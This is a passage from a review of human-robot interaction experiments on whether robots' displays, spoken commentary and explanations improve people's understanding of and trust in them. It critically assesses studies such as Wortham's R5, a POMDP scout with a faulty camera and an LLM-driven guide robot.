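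The reworded question was also the closest in these experiments to the nurse's question about why a robot has stopped. ABOD3 highlighted Sleep every time R5 stood motionless with its lights off, yet only six visitors gave the correct answer. Even if all six had seen the display, they would be fewer than a quarter of the 27 people who were shown it.

Many people made up stories to explain what they didn't understand. One participant with a STEM degree thought that R5 was "Trying to create a 3d map of the area?" and might be about to throw something into a bucket. Others with STEM degrees thought it was looking for certain colours, or trying to complete an abstract picture seen in the video. In most of these stories, the robot had more elaborate aims than it did in reality. Wortham and colleagues suggest that people without an accurate model of the robot build a plausible account from what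 they see in the scene and what they already know about robots.

People's reported understanding did not always rise with their scores. Online, 68 per cent of those who saw only the robot said they understood its objective, but as a group they earned less than a third of the marks. The display nearly doubled the average score online but barely changed how many people said they understood. Asking online viewers only whether they understood the robot would have missed this improvement. In the museum, both measures rose.

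### What the scores measure

These experiments compared people who had the display with people who did not, used a marker who could not favour either group, and found the same effect with a video and with a real robot. This is good evidence that live information from inside a robot can make a stranger's account of it more accurate. But the groups were not random. In the museum, a visitor's group depended on when they arrived, and the visitors who had the display were on average eight years younger and included nine people with science or technical degrees, compared with five in the other group. With fewer than 30 people in each group, these differences could explain some of the gap. There was also only one marker, so nobody can check how far a second would have agreed.

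Wortham and colleagues deliberately chose a coarse marking scheme because they were looking for a large effect on general understanding, so the scores can't distinguish a viewer who understood the robot from one who had only read a label. If the words "Detect Human" light up whenever the lamps flash, a viewer can write that the lamps have something to do with finding people. The museum visitors could also keep watching while they filled in the questionnaire. Neither experiment asked people to predict what R5 would do in a new situation, so neither measured simulatability. There was also no control group with an uninformative display, so some of the benefit may have come from people paying closer attention because they had a second thing to look at.

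Like "I saw you", the label could also mislead people. A dog would set off R5's heat sensor too, yet a simple answer such as "it is looking for people" would presumably earn full marks. *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (2025) identifies a similar gap in displays that overlay a robot's plans and perceptions on the user's view of the scene. These displays do not directly address how people understand the limits of what the robot can see.

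R5 is also a very simple robot. Its six drives fit on one screen and have ordinary words as names. A robot with hundreds of possible goals, or one whose decisions come from a neural network with no named parts, has no such short, readable list to display.

### Whether the robot was thinking

The researchers had expected people who saw the display to describe R5 in less human terms. Online, the share who said the robot was thinking instead rose from 36 to 65 per cent with the display, while ratings of its intelligence stayed almost the same. The researchers wrote for the World Economic Forum (2016) that people who saw the display were "twice as sure" that the robot was thinking. But the question allowed only yes or no, so the result shows how many people said yes, not how sure they were. The online result was also borderline (p = 0.050), and the smaller difference in the museum could easily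 be chance (p = 0.50).

If the effect is real, its cause is unclear. Wortham and colleagues suspect that people assume moving around a room is easy and are surprised to see how many steps it takes. Another possible cause is the wording of the display's labels. "Sleep" and "Detect Human" describe things animals and people do, and labels such as "low-power timer" and "heat threshold" might have had the opposite effect. Neither experiment varied the labels.

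No fact about R5 makes "yes" or "no" the correct answer, so we can't call the online result a mistake caused by the display. In the functional sense, R5's active drive is its goal, and a viewer who names that drive is right. Whether choosing from a ranked list several times a second counts as thinking depends on what a person means by "thinking". The result suggests that people can become readier to describe a machine in mental terms while learning more about how it works. Researchers therefore can't take such language as a sign that someone has misunderstood.

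Wortham and colleagues were partly responding to a principle, which Bryson had helped draft, that a robot's machine nature should be transparent. They told World Economic Forum readers that the result was encouraging because a robot could be openly a machine and still be engaging. The result might be less reassuring to someone worried about the illusion of emotions and intent.

Questions about particular mental states would have been more informative. For example, observers could have been asked whether R5 had sensed heat before its lights came on, and a marker could have checked their answers against the robot's log, which records events to the millisecond. They could also have been asked which drive would take over if the researcher walked away, and running the robot again would have shown whether they were right.

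### A robot that talks to itself

A monitor beside a robot's pen can't help people who meet a robot elsewhere. In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers (2017) instead had a robot say aloud which behaviour it was choosing as it acted. People who heard it understood the robot significantly better, by about as much as people with a display had in the earlier work. The voice had no significant effect on their emotional response, though it may have made them feel slightly more positive.

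*Robot transparency* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2017) points out that people who build robots also struggle to work out what their own machines are doing by watching them. It recommends both the display and the voice, which might help builders understand their robots.

For his 2018 doctoral thesis, *Using Other Minds*, Wortham added larger and more international samples through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Both kinds of output still improved accuracy significantly. But average accuracy did not exceed 59 per cent in any experiment in the thesis, and he concluded that untrained observers' models remain inaccurate even with help. The museum visitors' 3.52 points out of 6 come to 58.7 per cent, so theirs may well be the highest average. If so, and if the maximum score was really 8, the true highest average would be lower.

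According to Wortham, hearing a robot talk on video also made observers much more confident in reporting that they understood its behaviour, and he wondered whether people "might be more easily deceived by talking robots than silent ones". The display had produced no such rise among the online viewers. If a voice improves accuracy about as much as a display does but raises confidence far more, more people will be sure of wrong beliefs. A useful follow-up would be to have the robot announce behaviours at random. If listeners still said they understood it, their confidence would come more from hearing a voice than from what the robot said.

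A robot's appearance also affects what observers believe about it. When Wortham fitted the robot with a simple bee-like cover, people rated it as more intelligent and more likeable than a very similar robot that looked like a machine, although the two behaved almost identically. Their beliefs about the covered robot were also more accurate, perhaps because they watched it more closely. But the cover drew their attention away from the transparency measures, so those measures helped less.

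### Displays, commentaries and answers

R5's diagram and the muttering robot's speech are self-explanations in a broad sense, but they don't meet the stricter definition of an explanation as an answer to a question about why something happened. The diagram shows which drive is active, but the viewer has to look at the right moment and work out why that drive took over. With spoken commentary, the listener doesn't need to know where to look, but "detecting human" still only describes what the robot is doing. Neither the diagram nor the speech would help someone who wonders why the robot ignored the person beside it a minute ago.

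A robot that answers questions gives explanations when the listener wants them and can address what puzzles her. But Wortham and colleagues argue that dialogue is unsuitable in some circumstances because it takes computing power, time and the user's attention. They were interested in chance encounters with robots, where there may be no time for a conversation.

The type of question an explanation answers may affect whether it increases trust as well as understanding. *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (2019) cites a 2009 study by Lim, Dey and Avrahami, which tested systems other than robots. In that study, explaining why a system had behaved as it did increased both understanding and trust, while explaining why it had not done something else increased only understanding.

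Ramaraj, Sahay and colleagues compared answers with visual displays in a single experiment in *Towards using transparency mechanisms to build better mental models*. Their robot, Rosie, learns games and household tasks from instructions in ordinary language, and it often fails because its teacher doesn't know which words it has learned. Ramaraj (2021) gives a simple example in *Robots that Help Humans Build Better Mental Models of Robots*. A robot has learned to call two objects "small block" and "medium block", so when its teacher correctly says that a blue block is on a green block, it replies that it doesn't see that. The teacher might suspect a problem with the camera, but asking the robot to describe the scene makes the cause clear.

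In the experiment, 64 people on Mechanical Turk saw 12 failures of this general kind in a simulated setting. For each failure, they described the cause in their own words, chose a cause from a list with one correct option, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Sometimes they could ask the robot questions, such as "What do you see?" or what a term like "matched" meant. At other times they could open a visual display of the objects and their properties, or had both aids or neither.

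Some failures involved only common words, such as colours, and people without help identified the cause of these 78 per cent of the time. Other failures involved words that the robot defined in an unusual way, or conditions hidden inside a definition. For example, a location might count as "captured" only if it was below a red block, which nobody could guess from the word. People without help identified the cause of these failures only 29 per cent of the time. The figure was 44 per cent with the visual display, 53 per cent with answers to questions, and 56 per cent with both.

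The improvement was statistically significant for the answers and for the combination but not for the display alone. This doesn't establish that answers work better than displays, because the gap between them was only about 10 percentage points and Ramaraj and colleagues report no significant difference between the two. If they divided the conditions evenly, they had only about 16 responses per failure in each condition, so they could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the display.

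Rosie reported what it perceived and how it defined its terms. These weren't answers to why-questions either, so the person had to work out why the robot had failed. People could evidently do this about half the time when they had the right facts. The experiment did not include an answer such as "I failed because that location is not below a red block", which would have told them the reason and might have raised the score much further.

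This test is stronger than R5's in one respect, because every failure had a single correct cause and the score did not depend on a marker's judgement. A person who can find the cause can also do something about it. But the conditions were favourable, because the researchers had prepared the answers for each failure and the robot could state the missing fact accurately. If the robot had mistaken a shadow for a block, it would have reported the block just as confidently.

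The confidence ratings resemble Wortham's findings. On the difficult failures, people with no aid were wrong about 70 per cent of the time, but their median confidence was still 4 out of 5. When people received answers to their questions, median confidence rose to 5, but they were still wrong nearly half the time. In her summary of the study, *Transparency Mechanisms to Improve Robot Failure Identification*, Ramaraj describes people's mental models as better with the aids but still not accurate.

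### Robots out of sight

People watching R5 could see what it did, but the operator of an underwater vehicle may see only a dot moving across a screen, so she relies more on what the system tells her. *Natural Language Interaction to Facilitate Mental Models of Remote Robots* (Chiyah Garcia, Lopes and Hastie, 2020) describes MIRIAM, a conversational assistant that links an operator to several drones, ground robots and underwater vehicles. It gives updates, answers questions and explains, for instance, that a robot with a low battery can't go on an inspection.

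They report that in an earlier experiment from 2018, MIRIAM's explanations "marginally improved" operators' mental models of what the vehicles were doing and how they worked. What the assistant said and how it said it also significantly affected how those models changed during the session. However, the researchers measured only perceived understanding, by asking people to rate statements before and after the explanations. Given the results from R5 and Rosie, a marginal rise in perceived understanding is weak evidence that the operators' beliefs became more accurate.

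The content of such explanations doesn't always come from the vehicle either. In *Explain Yourself*, Chiyah Garcia, Laskov and colleagues (2018) had an expert describe aloud what the vehicle was doing during a mission and why, then used this account to build a model of the vehicle's behaviour for a related chat interface. The method works with any kind of control program. They predicted that the explanations would suit operators well because the expert belonged to the same group of users. But if the expert has misunderstood the vehicle, the interface will present the expert's mistake to operators as the vehicle's own explanation. R5's display could not have this problem because it took its content from the planner.

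Researchers who study pilots and other operators test what people know more strictly, by asking factual questions during a task and checking the answers. They usually separate three levels: perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (2026) used such questions with 30 people who worked with a robot. Half used an augmented-reality interface, which draws information over the real scene, and half used a mobile one.

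When asked where the robot was in relation to them, 13 of the 15 people with augmented reality answered correctly, compared with 7 of the 15 with the mobile interface (p = 0.02). This was the only one of three perception questions about the robot to show a significant benefit, and the result would narrowly miss significance after a standard correction for asking three questions. Augmented reality did not reliably improve answers to questions about comprehension or projection, on which people generally did worse. The nurse in the corridor would mostly ask those two kinds of questions, since she can already see where the robot is.

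### When people start with the wrong idea

Everyone in these experiments began with some idea of what the robot was for. An experiment with 120 observers at the University of Central Florida varied that idea directly. Some observers learned beforehand that the robot was a security guard, some learned that it was a groundskeeper, and some learned nothing about its role. They then watched it behave as a guard or a groundskeeper and interpreted its movements.

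Observers who had the right role in mind were significantly more accurate than those with no particular role in mind. The wrong role significantly reduced accuracy only in some circumstances, probably because some behaviour is hard to fit to the wrong role. It could also leave people sure of false interpretations. Someone who believes a robot is a guard can mistake its slow pass along a fence for a patrol and never find out that it was inspecting the hedge, but she will probably reconsider if it starts pulling up weeds.

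The experimenter supplied the information about the role, so this was not a test of self-explanation. The result does suggest that a brief statement of purpose, which Sanneman and Shah recommend that robots give, can help people interpret everything that follows, though a false one can do lasting harm. It also offers one reason why R5's observers did no better. A visitor who had already decided the robot was making a map could see Roam and Moving So Look light up and take both as confirmation.

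In the Florida experiment, observers who interpreted the robot's movements more accurately also tended to rate it as more intelligent, safer and more trustworthy. This correlation doesn't show that understanding the robot made people trust it.

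## Experiments on trust and on decisions to follow a robot

Whether an explanation should raise someone's trust in a robot depends on how often the robot is right. In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) varied the robot's accuracy by simulating a scout whose recommendations were either always right or sometimes wrong. Participants decided whether to follow each recommendation, then learned whether it was correct.

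### From calculations to sentences

The scout chose its recommendations with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical description of a decision made without knowing all the relevant facts. It includes the possible states of the world, some of them hidden, such as whether there are gunmen inside a building. It also includes the actions the robot can take, the probability of each outcome, the possible sensor readings, how likely each reading is in each state, and a reward or penalty for each result.

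Like the corridor robot, the scout updated its beliefs with each sensor reading and chose the action with the best expected result. Its rewards favoured searching every building, keeping its human teammate healthy and finishing quickly. If the designers had put less weight on health, the scout might have let its teammate enter riskier buildings to save time.

Because the program stores these quantities separately, it can report any of them by filling in the blanks in a prepared sentence.

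| Part of the POMDP | What it contains | What the robot can tell its teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The recommendation it has chosen | "I think the doctor's office is safe." |
| Belief | How probable it considers each hidden state | "I am 67% confident about this assessment." |
| Outcome | How likely each result is | There is a 33% chance of injury without protective gear. |
| Observation | What the sensors returned | "My sensors have detected traces of dangerous chemicals." |
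| Sensor model | How often it expects a sensor to be wrong | The camera software will miss armed gunmen 30% of the time. |
| Reward | What it counts as good or bad | Going in without gear is dangerous, but wearing it will slow you down a little. |

To find the chance of injury, the program multiplies the probability it assigns to each state by the probability of injury in that state and adds up the results. If it assigns a 33 per cent probability to danger, and danger always injures an unprotected person, that person's chance of injury is 33 per cent.

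A robot's stated confidence can match its belief and still mislead people. Suppose there are gunmen in half of all buildings. According to the robot's sensor model, its camera misses them 30 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm. When the camera detects nothing, the probability of gunmen falls to (0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.23, so the robot reports that it is 77 per cent confident the building is safe. If the camera is not working, it detects nothing in any building, so the true probability of gunmen is still 50 per cent.

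A working microphone would help. If it picked up talk that was twice as likely to be heard with gunmen present as without them, the robot's confidence that the building was safe would drop to about 63 per cent. The robot might still recommend going in without gear, but its teammate would have the lower figure as a warning.

### A scout with a faulty camera

Wang and colleagues recruited 160 people on Mechanical Turk to play three missions each. Each mission was a search of eight buildings in a foreign town. A robot scout scanned each building with a weapons sensor, a camera and a microphone, then declared it safe or dangerous, and the participant chose whether to put on protective gear. Anyone who entered a dangerous building without gear died in the simulation, and the team had to search the whole town again. Putting the gear on and taking it off each took about 30 seconds, so wearing it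 in every building would add eight minutes to a mission.

One version of the robot was always right. The other had a faulty camera that could miss gunmen, so it sometimes declared a dangerous building safe but never the reverse. Participants received the robot's recommendation alone, with a confidence figure, or with a description of what its three sensors had detected. Each person worked with only one version of the robot and one kind of message. After excluding 20 people with incomplete data, the researchers analysed the remaining 140.

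| | Faulty robot, no explanation | Faulty robot, confidence | Faulty robot, observations | Perfect robot, no explanation | Perfect robot, confidence | Perfect robot, observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in its ability (1–7) | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 | 6.39 | 6.18 | 6.57 |
| Perceived understanding (1–7) | 3.66 | 5.51 | 5.71 | 5.82 | 5.53 | 6.27 |
| Recommendations followed | 74.2% | 84.6% | 81.5% | 93.4% | 87.8% | 93.0% |
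| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 91.9% | 87.0% | 93.4% | 87.8% | 93.0% |
| Successful missions | 52.2% | 97.1% | 93.7% | 77.4% | 94.7% | 91.7% |

When the robot was faulty, both kinds of explanation significantly improved every measure in the table except the share of recommendations followed. They made no significant difference to any measure when the robot was perfect. People still ignored between 7 and 12 per cent of the perfect robot's recommendations, although all of them were right. They ignored the most when it gave confidence figures. This difference could be due to chance, or people may be more willing to overrule a robot that expresses some doubt.

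### Was the trust calibrated?

People trusted the faulty robot more when it explained itself, and they also made better decisions. Average trust rose from 4.31 to 6.15, which could look like overtrust because the robot was no more reliable with explanations. Wang and colleagues put its error rate at 16.7 per cent, so someone who always obeyed would have been right about 83 per cent of the time. People without explanations were right 71.9 per cent of the time, compared with 91.9 per cent for people given confidence figures. Obeying more often couldn't by itself have raised accuracy above 83 per cent, so people with confidence figures must have overruled the robot on many of the occasions when it was wrong.

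The published averages allow a rough estimate of how often participants overruled a wrong recommendation. A participant decides correctly either by following a correct recommendation or by overruling a wrong one. If k is the share of decisions that were correct, c the share that followed the robot and w the share of recommendations that were wrong, then participants overruled a wrong recommendation in (k − c + w) / 2 of all decisions. For participants with confidence figures, this is (0.919 − 0.846 + 0.167) / 2 = 0.12 of all decisions, which means they overruled 72 per cent of the robot's wrong recommendations.

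| Estimate for the faulty robot | No explanation | Confidence | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations that people followed | 78% | 96% | 91% |
| Wrong recommendations that people followed | 57% | 28% | 34% |

This calculation assumes that every group encountered errors at the same rate. That may not be quite true, because people who failed had to search the town again, but the differences are large. With explanations, people followed more of the good advice and less of the bad.

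Their trust ratings didn't distinguish the two robots in the same way. Without explanations, people rated the perfect robot about two points higher than the faulty one. With confidence figures, they rated the two almost the same (6.18 and 6.15). A researcher who had only the questionnaires might conclude that explanations had made people worse at telling a good robot from a bad one.

Wang and colleagues suggest that people trusted the faulty robot more because the additional information made it more useful. This is reasonable, since a scout that signals when it is unsure is a better teammate than an equally faulty one that doesn't. But the trust would be misplaced if the person later worked with the robot without its confidence figures.

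The confidence figures were useful because the robot's other sensors still worked. When the microphone and camera readings conflicted, the robot's confidence fell, and participants could learn to distrust any recommendation below, say, 75 per cent. Participants who received the robot's observations could notice that the camera had found nothing but the microphone had picked up an unfriendly conversation. Neither strategy would work if a robot's only relevant sensor failed and its program did not detect the failure.

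The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether participants understood the robot. They asked them to rate statements such as "I understand the robot's decision-making process". For the faulty robot, confidence figures raised these ratings from 3.66 to 5.51, even though a percentage does not show how the robot arrived at it. Participants who received only percentages could not have known that the camera was at fault, so they could not have told an engineer what to repair.

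People also reported understanding the perfect robot well when it gave no explanation. They rated their understanding at 5.82, higher than the rating given by people who received confidence figures from the faulty robot. They apparently took the robot's success as a sign that they understood it.

### An explanation that people couldn't use

Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, added a message that described only what the weapons sensor and the camera had detected. Their averages for the other conditions are almost identical to those in the first paper, so the two papers seem to share data. The second shouldn't count as a replication.

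With the faulty robot, people given the two-sensor message rated their understanding at 4.46, compared with 3.66 for those given no explanation. But their trust was no higher (4.28), and they made about as many correct decisions (74.0 per cent) and succeeded in only 43.0 per cent of missions. In a preliminary analysis, perceived understanding was the only measure that rose significantly.

The message did not help because the robot's camera could miss gunmen. If the robot reported none, the participant could not tell whether the building was empty. The longer message also described what the microphone had picked up, which gave her a second source of evidence about the same danger. It differed in another way too, because it included advice about protective gear that the researchers later removed as redundant. Still, the result shows that an explanation can make people feel better informed without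 helping them decide what to do.

The second paper also shows that Wang and colleagues collected the data in two rounds, which weakens the main comparison. The first round compared no explanation with the two-sensor message. Judging by the participant numbers, everyone who received confidence figures or the three-sensor message took part in the second round. Wang and colleagues therefore didn't randomly assign people to receive either the most useful explanations or none, and the two rounds may have attracted different people.

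The other weakness is that all 18 people excluded from this analysis for incomplete data had been in groups with explanations. If people who were struggling were more likely to give up, the averages for those who remained would overstate the benefit of the explanations. A 20-point difference in correct decisions seems too large to result from this alone, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

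### Predicting a robot that opens bottles

Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) measured both trust and simulatability in *A tale of two explanations*. Their robot learned to open medicine bottles from 64 human demonstrations, recorded with a glove that measured hand position and force. Some bottles had safety caps that a person must push or pinch before twisting, which is hard to learn by watching because the force on the cap is invisible.

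The robot used two programs to choose its actions. One was a planner that had learned the orders in which people performed actions such as pushing, twisting and pulling, with a probability for each possible next step. The other was a neural network that used the forces on the gripper to predict what a human demonstrator would do next. The robot opened bottles significantly more often with both programs than with either one alone.

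Edmonds and colleagues randomly divided 150 people into five groups. Everyone watched one video of the robot opening a bottle and another of it failing to open the same bottle. One group saw only the videos. Each of the other four groups also saw one of the following: a live display of the planner's decisions, a live picture of the forces on the gripper, both, or a short written summary at the end of why the robot had succeeded or failed.

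Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the robot's ability to open a medicine bottle. Afterwards, they watched a new attempt without any explanation and predicted the robot's next action at several points, choosing from eight options. Every group did better than the 12.5 per cent accuracy expected from random guessing.

| Explanation | Trust, compared with video only | Prediction accuracy, compared with video only |
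|---|---|---|
| Planner and forces | Higher (p = 0.019) | Higher (p = 0.002) |
| Planner only | Higher (p = 0.027) | Higher (p = 0.004) |
| Forces only | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Written summary | No significant difference | Higher (p = 0.036) |

Edmonds and colleagues treat prediction accuracy as a second measure of trust, reasoning that people trust a machine more when they believe it is competent and can predict what it will do. But the written summary improved prediction without a significant rise in trust, so the two are better treated as separate measures. Edmonds and colleagues conclude that summaries are not an effective way to gain trust, though the summary did modestly help observers form accurate beliefs about the robot.

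The increase in trust among people who saw the planner is harder to evaluate. All five groups had watched the robot succeed once and fail once, so no group had seen it perform better. The researchers suggest that the planner display made people feel the robot was actively making rational decisions. They compared the groups' ratings with one another but not with how often the robot opened the bottle, so the results don't show whether the more trusting groups judged its reliability more accurately.

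The evidence on prediction is also stronger than the evidence on trust. Five groups allow ten pairwise comparisons on each measure, so under a strict correction a result would need a p-value below 0.005. The prediction results for both planner displays would meet this threshold, but none of the trust results would.

The display of forces apparently added little for observers, although the robot needed force information to open the most complicated bottle. A designer who wanted to maximise trust might therefore show only the planner and leave out much of what determined the robot's actions. People may have found named actions easier to follow than changing colours on a gripper. The names would also have helped them answer the prediction questions, which asked about the same actions on the same bottle. Predictions about an unfamiliar bottle would have better tested whether they understood how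 the robot chose its actions.

### Judging a robot's route

Chakraborti and colleagues turned their mock rescue operation into a game to test model reconciliation, in which a robot corrects a person's beliefs until its plan makes sense to them. Each of 27 people saw 12 maps of a damaged building and judged whether the robot's route was the best one or just one that would work. Players gained 50 points for a correct judgement and lost 20 for a wrong one. They could skip a map without losing points, or give up 5 points for an explanation, which consisted of corrections to their map.

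A large majority of the people who requested an explanation judged the route correctly, but there was no comparison group without access to explanations. In most cases, the right answer was that the route was the best one, so someone who accepted the robot's choice after any explanation would have scored well. On a few maps, some explanations showed only that the route was passable. People usually judged those cases correctly too, which is better evidence that they were reasoning about the corrections.

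The experiment also measured how much worse a robot's routes become when it behaves as people expect. Routes that were best on the robot's own map had an average cost of 5.5 and required an average of 2.5 corrections. Routes that looked best on the person's outdated map required no corrections but had a cost of 16. People still asked for an explanation of these routes about a third of the time, perhaps because the game penalised mistakes more heavily than questions.

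Before this game, 22 other people had taken the robot's role and explained routes to a teammate by annotating a map. Most pointed out every difference between the two maps, but when the researchers asked them to be brief, most gave only the minimum needed. They were more sure that corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and some added notes comparing the costs of alternative routes.

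Most players in the game strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had increased. But the robot never proposed an impassable route, so the game could not show whether players would catch a serious mistake. Wang's faulty scout was a more demanding test because following it could end a mission.

### Explanations with little content

An experiment on robots' explanations should ideally include a comparison robot that answers just as readily as the explaining one but conveys little, because people may respond to the mere fact that it answered. *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) included such a comparison. Its imaginary robot shops for a pair of glasses and a watch but can afford only one. The robot has a rule to leave the shop with everything the user wants and a stronger rule against leaving with anything it hasn't paid for,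 so it buys the glasses and leaves the watch behind.

When someone asks why the robot did something, the program first checks whether the robot did it and could have done otherwise. If so, the program works out an alternative and compares which rules each option would break. If the person asks why the robot didn't leave with everything, it answers that doing so would have broken a more important rule. If the person asks how, it explains that it would have picked up both items, paid for the watch and walked out with the glasses.

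The researchers showed transcripts to 89 people on Mechanical Turk. Some read full answers like these. Others read vague answers that gave no details, such as "The alternative would have broken more important rules". A third group read answers that had the same content as the full ones but stated the rules in stilted wording close to the original logic.

People who read the full answers agreed more strongly that they understood how the robot made decisions than people in either other group. They also reported more trust than people who read the stilted answers (p = 0.004), but not significantly more than people who read the vague ones (p = 0.060). Kasenberg and colleagues nevertheless say that both comparisons confirmed their hypothesis about trust.

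With around 30 people per group, the experiment could well have been too small to establish a real advantage for the full answers. No group had a robot that refused to answer, so the result can't show how much trust comes from receiving any explanation at all. The researchers also didn't check anyone's understanding, for example by asking what the robot would do if the watch were free.

### A robot that thinks aloud

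*Robot's Inner Speech Effects on Human Trust and Anthropomorphism* (Pipitone, Geraci and colleagues, 2023) found no effect on trust when a robot voiced what sounded like private thoughts. Fifty-one people worked with the robot Pepper to lay a virtual table on a tablet. For 33, Pepper gave ordinary replies and also talked to itself in a different voice while its lights changed colour. The other 18 heard only the ordinary replies.

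Trust rose by about 9 points out of 100 in both groups (p = 0.94 for the difference between the increases). The researchers suggest that it rose because none of the participants had met a robot in person before. Based on a calculation from the published averages and standard deviations, the data are still consistent with a true effect of inner speech of about 6 points in either direction. The groups were also uneven, because many people in the comparison group dropped out after the first questionnaire.

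The inner speech made the robot appear more alive and more intelligent. Average ratings of its intelligence rose from 3.89 to 4.18 out of 5 among people who heard the inner speech and fell slightly, from 4.16 to 4.02, among those who did not. But the researchers had written the sentences in advance, and the program looked up the one that matched each event, without any deliberation. For instance, when a user insisted on putting the knife on the wrong side of the plate, the robot would say to itself that it didn't want to disappoint him.

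The experiment did not test what people believed about how the robot worked, so it can't show whether the speech misled them. But people had little basis for rating the robot as more intelligent, since it could lay a table equally well in both groups. Wortham and Rogers's muttering robot, by contrast, announced behaviours it had actually selected, and its listeners understood it better.

### Confident words from a guide robot

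Language models now let robots comment on what they are doing without prepared sentences. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, Young, Lian and colleagues (2026) had a four-legged robot guide people along a hallway. Every few seconds, a language model received a list of detected obstacles and produced a comment of up to eight words, which the robot spoke. In two of the three versions, the model also received the robot's planned route. One of these two used more camera frames and spoke every two seconds instead of every three.

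Twelve people tried all three versions. Two were blind or visually impaired, and the other ten wore eye masks. They gave the highest ratings to the version that included the route and spoke every three seconds. It scored 3.74 out of 5 for satisfaction with the explanations, compared with 3.26 for the more talkative version. It also scored higher for trust, 3.81 against 3.49. After correction, the difference in satisfaction was significant but the difference in trust was not (p = 0.063).

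Satisfaction and trust were very strongly correlated (r = 0.949). Young and colleagues take this as evidence that better explanations are critical for increasing trust, but a correlation can't establish this. People rated both after the same walk, and someone who had enjoyed it might have rated both highly. All three versions included explanations, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have trusted a robot that gave no explanations less.

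It also doesn't show that the trust was justified. Both versions with route information sometimes announced a turn that wasn't there, and people rated one of them highest. The detector also failed to recognise walls and support beams, and some participants had minor collisions with them.

Both participants who were blind or visually impaired said the robot's definite language made it more trustworthy, and one remarked that it "wasn't guessing". But the program told the model to keep its comments very short, which left little room to express doubt, and didn't give it the detector's confidence in each object. The robot would therefore probably have sounded just as definite about an obstacle it had barely detected. Wang's participants benefited because the scout expressed less confidence when it was more likely to be wrong, a kind of warning that users who can't see the hallway particularly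 need.

### Higher trust without better decisions

Bauer, Gachot and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction*, cite Yuan and colleagues (2022) as showing that robots' explanations may fail to improve people's understanding or decisions, because not all explanations are equally effective. Bauer and colleagues assessed eight studies of robots and people's beliefs about mental states, including Yuan and colleagues' study. By their criteria, none had checked whether the explanations matched the robot's internal reasoning.

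Explanations can also raise trust in an unreliable system without helping people use it. Wang and colleagues discuss a 2003 study by Dzindolet and colleagues in which an explanation given before people started using an automated system increased their trust in it, even when it was unreliable. Wang and colleagues compare this explanation to an excuse, because it accounted for mistakes in general but was not designed to help people recognise individual ones.

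Suppose the faulty scout had truthfully announced at the start of each mission that its camera sometimes misses gunmen. The warning might make people more forgiving when the robot made a mistake, but it would apply equally to every building the robot declared safe. Someone who relied on the robot's recommendations, with no other clues, could still make the right decision only about 83 per cent of the time. Because the warning has a likelihood ratio of 1, it could raise her trust without helping her decide which recommendations to reject.

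The timing of an explanation may matter for the same reason. In LeMasurier (2024), people trusted robots that predicted and explained problems in advance more than robots that explained failures after they occurred. They also considered the first kind more intelligent and rated its explanations as clearer and more timely. These results are still ratings, but an advance warning does give someone the chance to intervene.

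Effects on trust may also be temporary. Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, had people supervise a robot while working on another task, and measured trust by their behaviour. An explanation made a difference at first, but after several trials people trusted the robot equally whether or not they had received one. Their questionnaire answers did not reflect these changes, so a single questionnaire at the end could have missed them.

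## Field studies and surveys of what people understand and ask

People who share a workplace with a robot for weeks can correct their first impressions of it or become surer of them. In *Dynamics of Mental Models*, Gebellí, Garell and colleagues (2025) followed nursing staff through five weeks with a patrol robot and measured both what the staff knew about it and how well they thought they knew it.

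### Five weeks with a patrol robot

The robot worked in a rehabilitation unit for mainly elderly patients, driving round their rooms day and night. When it detected someone lying on the floor, a patient standing alone or a closed door that should have been open, the staff's phones sounded an alarm and showed a picture from the robot's camera. Staff could press a button marked "explain me more" for a prepared explanation of that type of alert. One explanation was that the robot had assumed a door was closed because it found no path into the room.

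Twenty-two nursing assistants and nine nurses took part. They answered the same questionnaire before and after a hands-on tutorial and then once a week, but only about 15 people completed each round because of holidays and shift changes. Six multiple-choice questions tested their understanding of the robot, such as what it does after a closed-door alarm or how it detects that someone is standing. Each question had five options, so random guessing would score about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Staff also rated how sure they were of each answer, and Gebellí and colleagues converted these ratings to the same scale to measure perceived understanding.

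Staff could not find out some of the answers. The tutorial covered only some of the robot's features, and people could learn about others by watching it work. The questions about how the robot detected closed doors and standing people counted as learnable only for those who had requested the relevant explanation.

| Comparison | Perceived understanding | Tested understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the tutorial, features it covered | 0.14 → 0.53 | 0.13 → 0.42 |
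| Before and after the tutorial, features it did not cover | 0.16 → 0.41 | 0.24 → 0.30 |
| Up to a week and at least a month of work, learnable features | 0.36 → 0.58 | 0.30 → 0.37 |
| Up to a week and at least a month of work, unlearnable features | 0.27 → 0.45 | 0.20 → 0.17 |

The tutorial significantly raised every score except tested understanding of the features it did not cover. The differences between newer and longer-serving staff could all be due to chance (p = 0.10 to 0.83).

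After the tutorial, staff felt much more confident about features that nobody had explained to them. Their confidence in these features rose by 0.25, nearly two thirds as much as for the features the tutorial covered. Some of the increase in perceived understanding after an explanation may therefore come from contact with the robot alone.

The gap between confidence and accuracy also widened with use. The more hours staff had spent logged in to the robot's app, the surer they were of their answers, both on features they could have learned (r = 0.62) and on those they could not (r = 0.30). Their test scores hardly rose with use for the learnable features (r = 0.10, not significant) and fell for the others (r = −0.40). Gebellí and colleagues suggest that the robot worked in ways staff did not expect, and that nothing corrected their intuitions. Even when staff were fairly sure of an answer,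 they often said they had guessed it.

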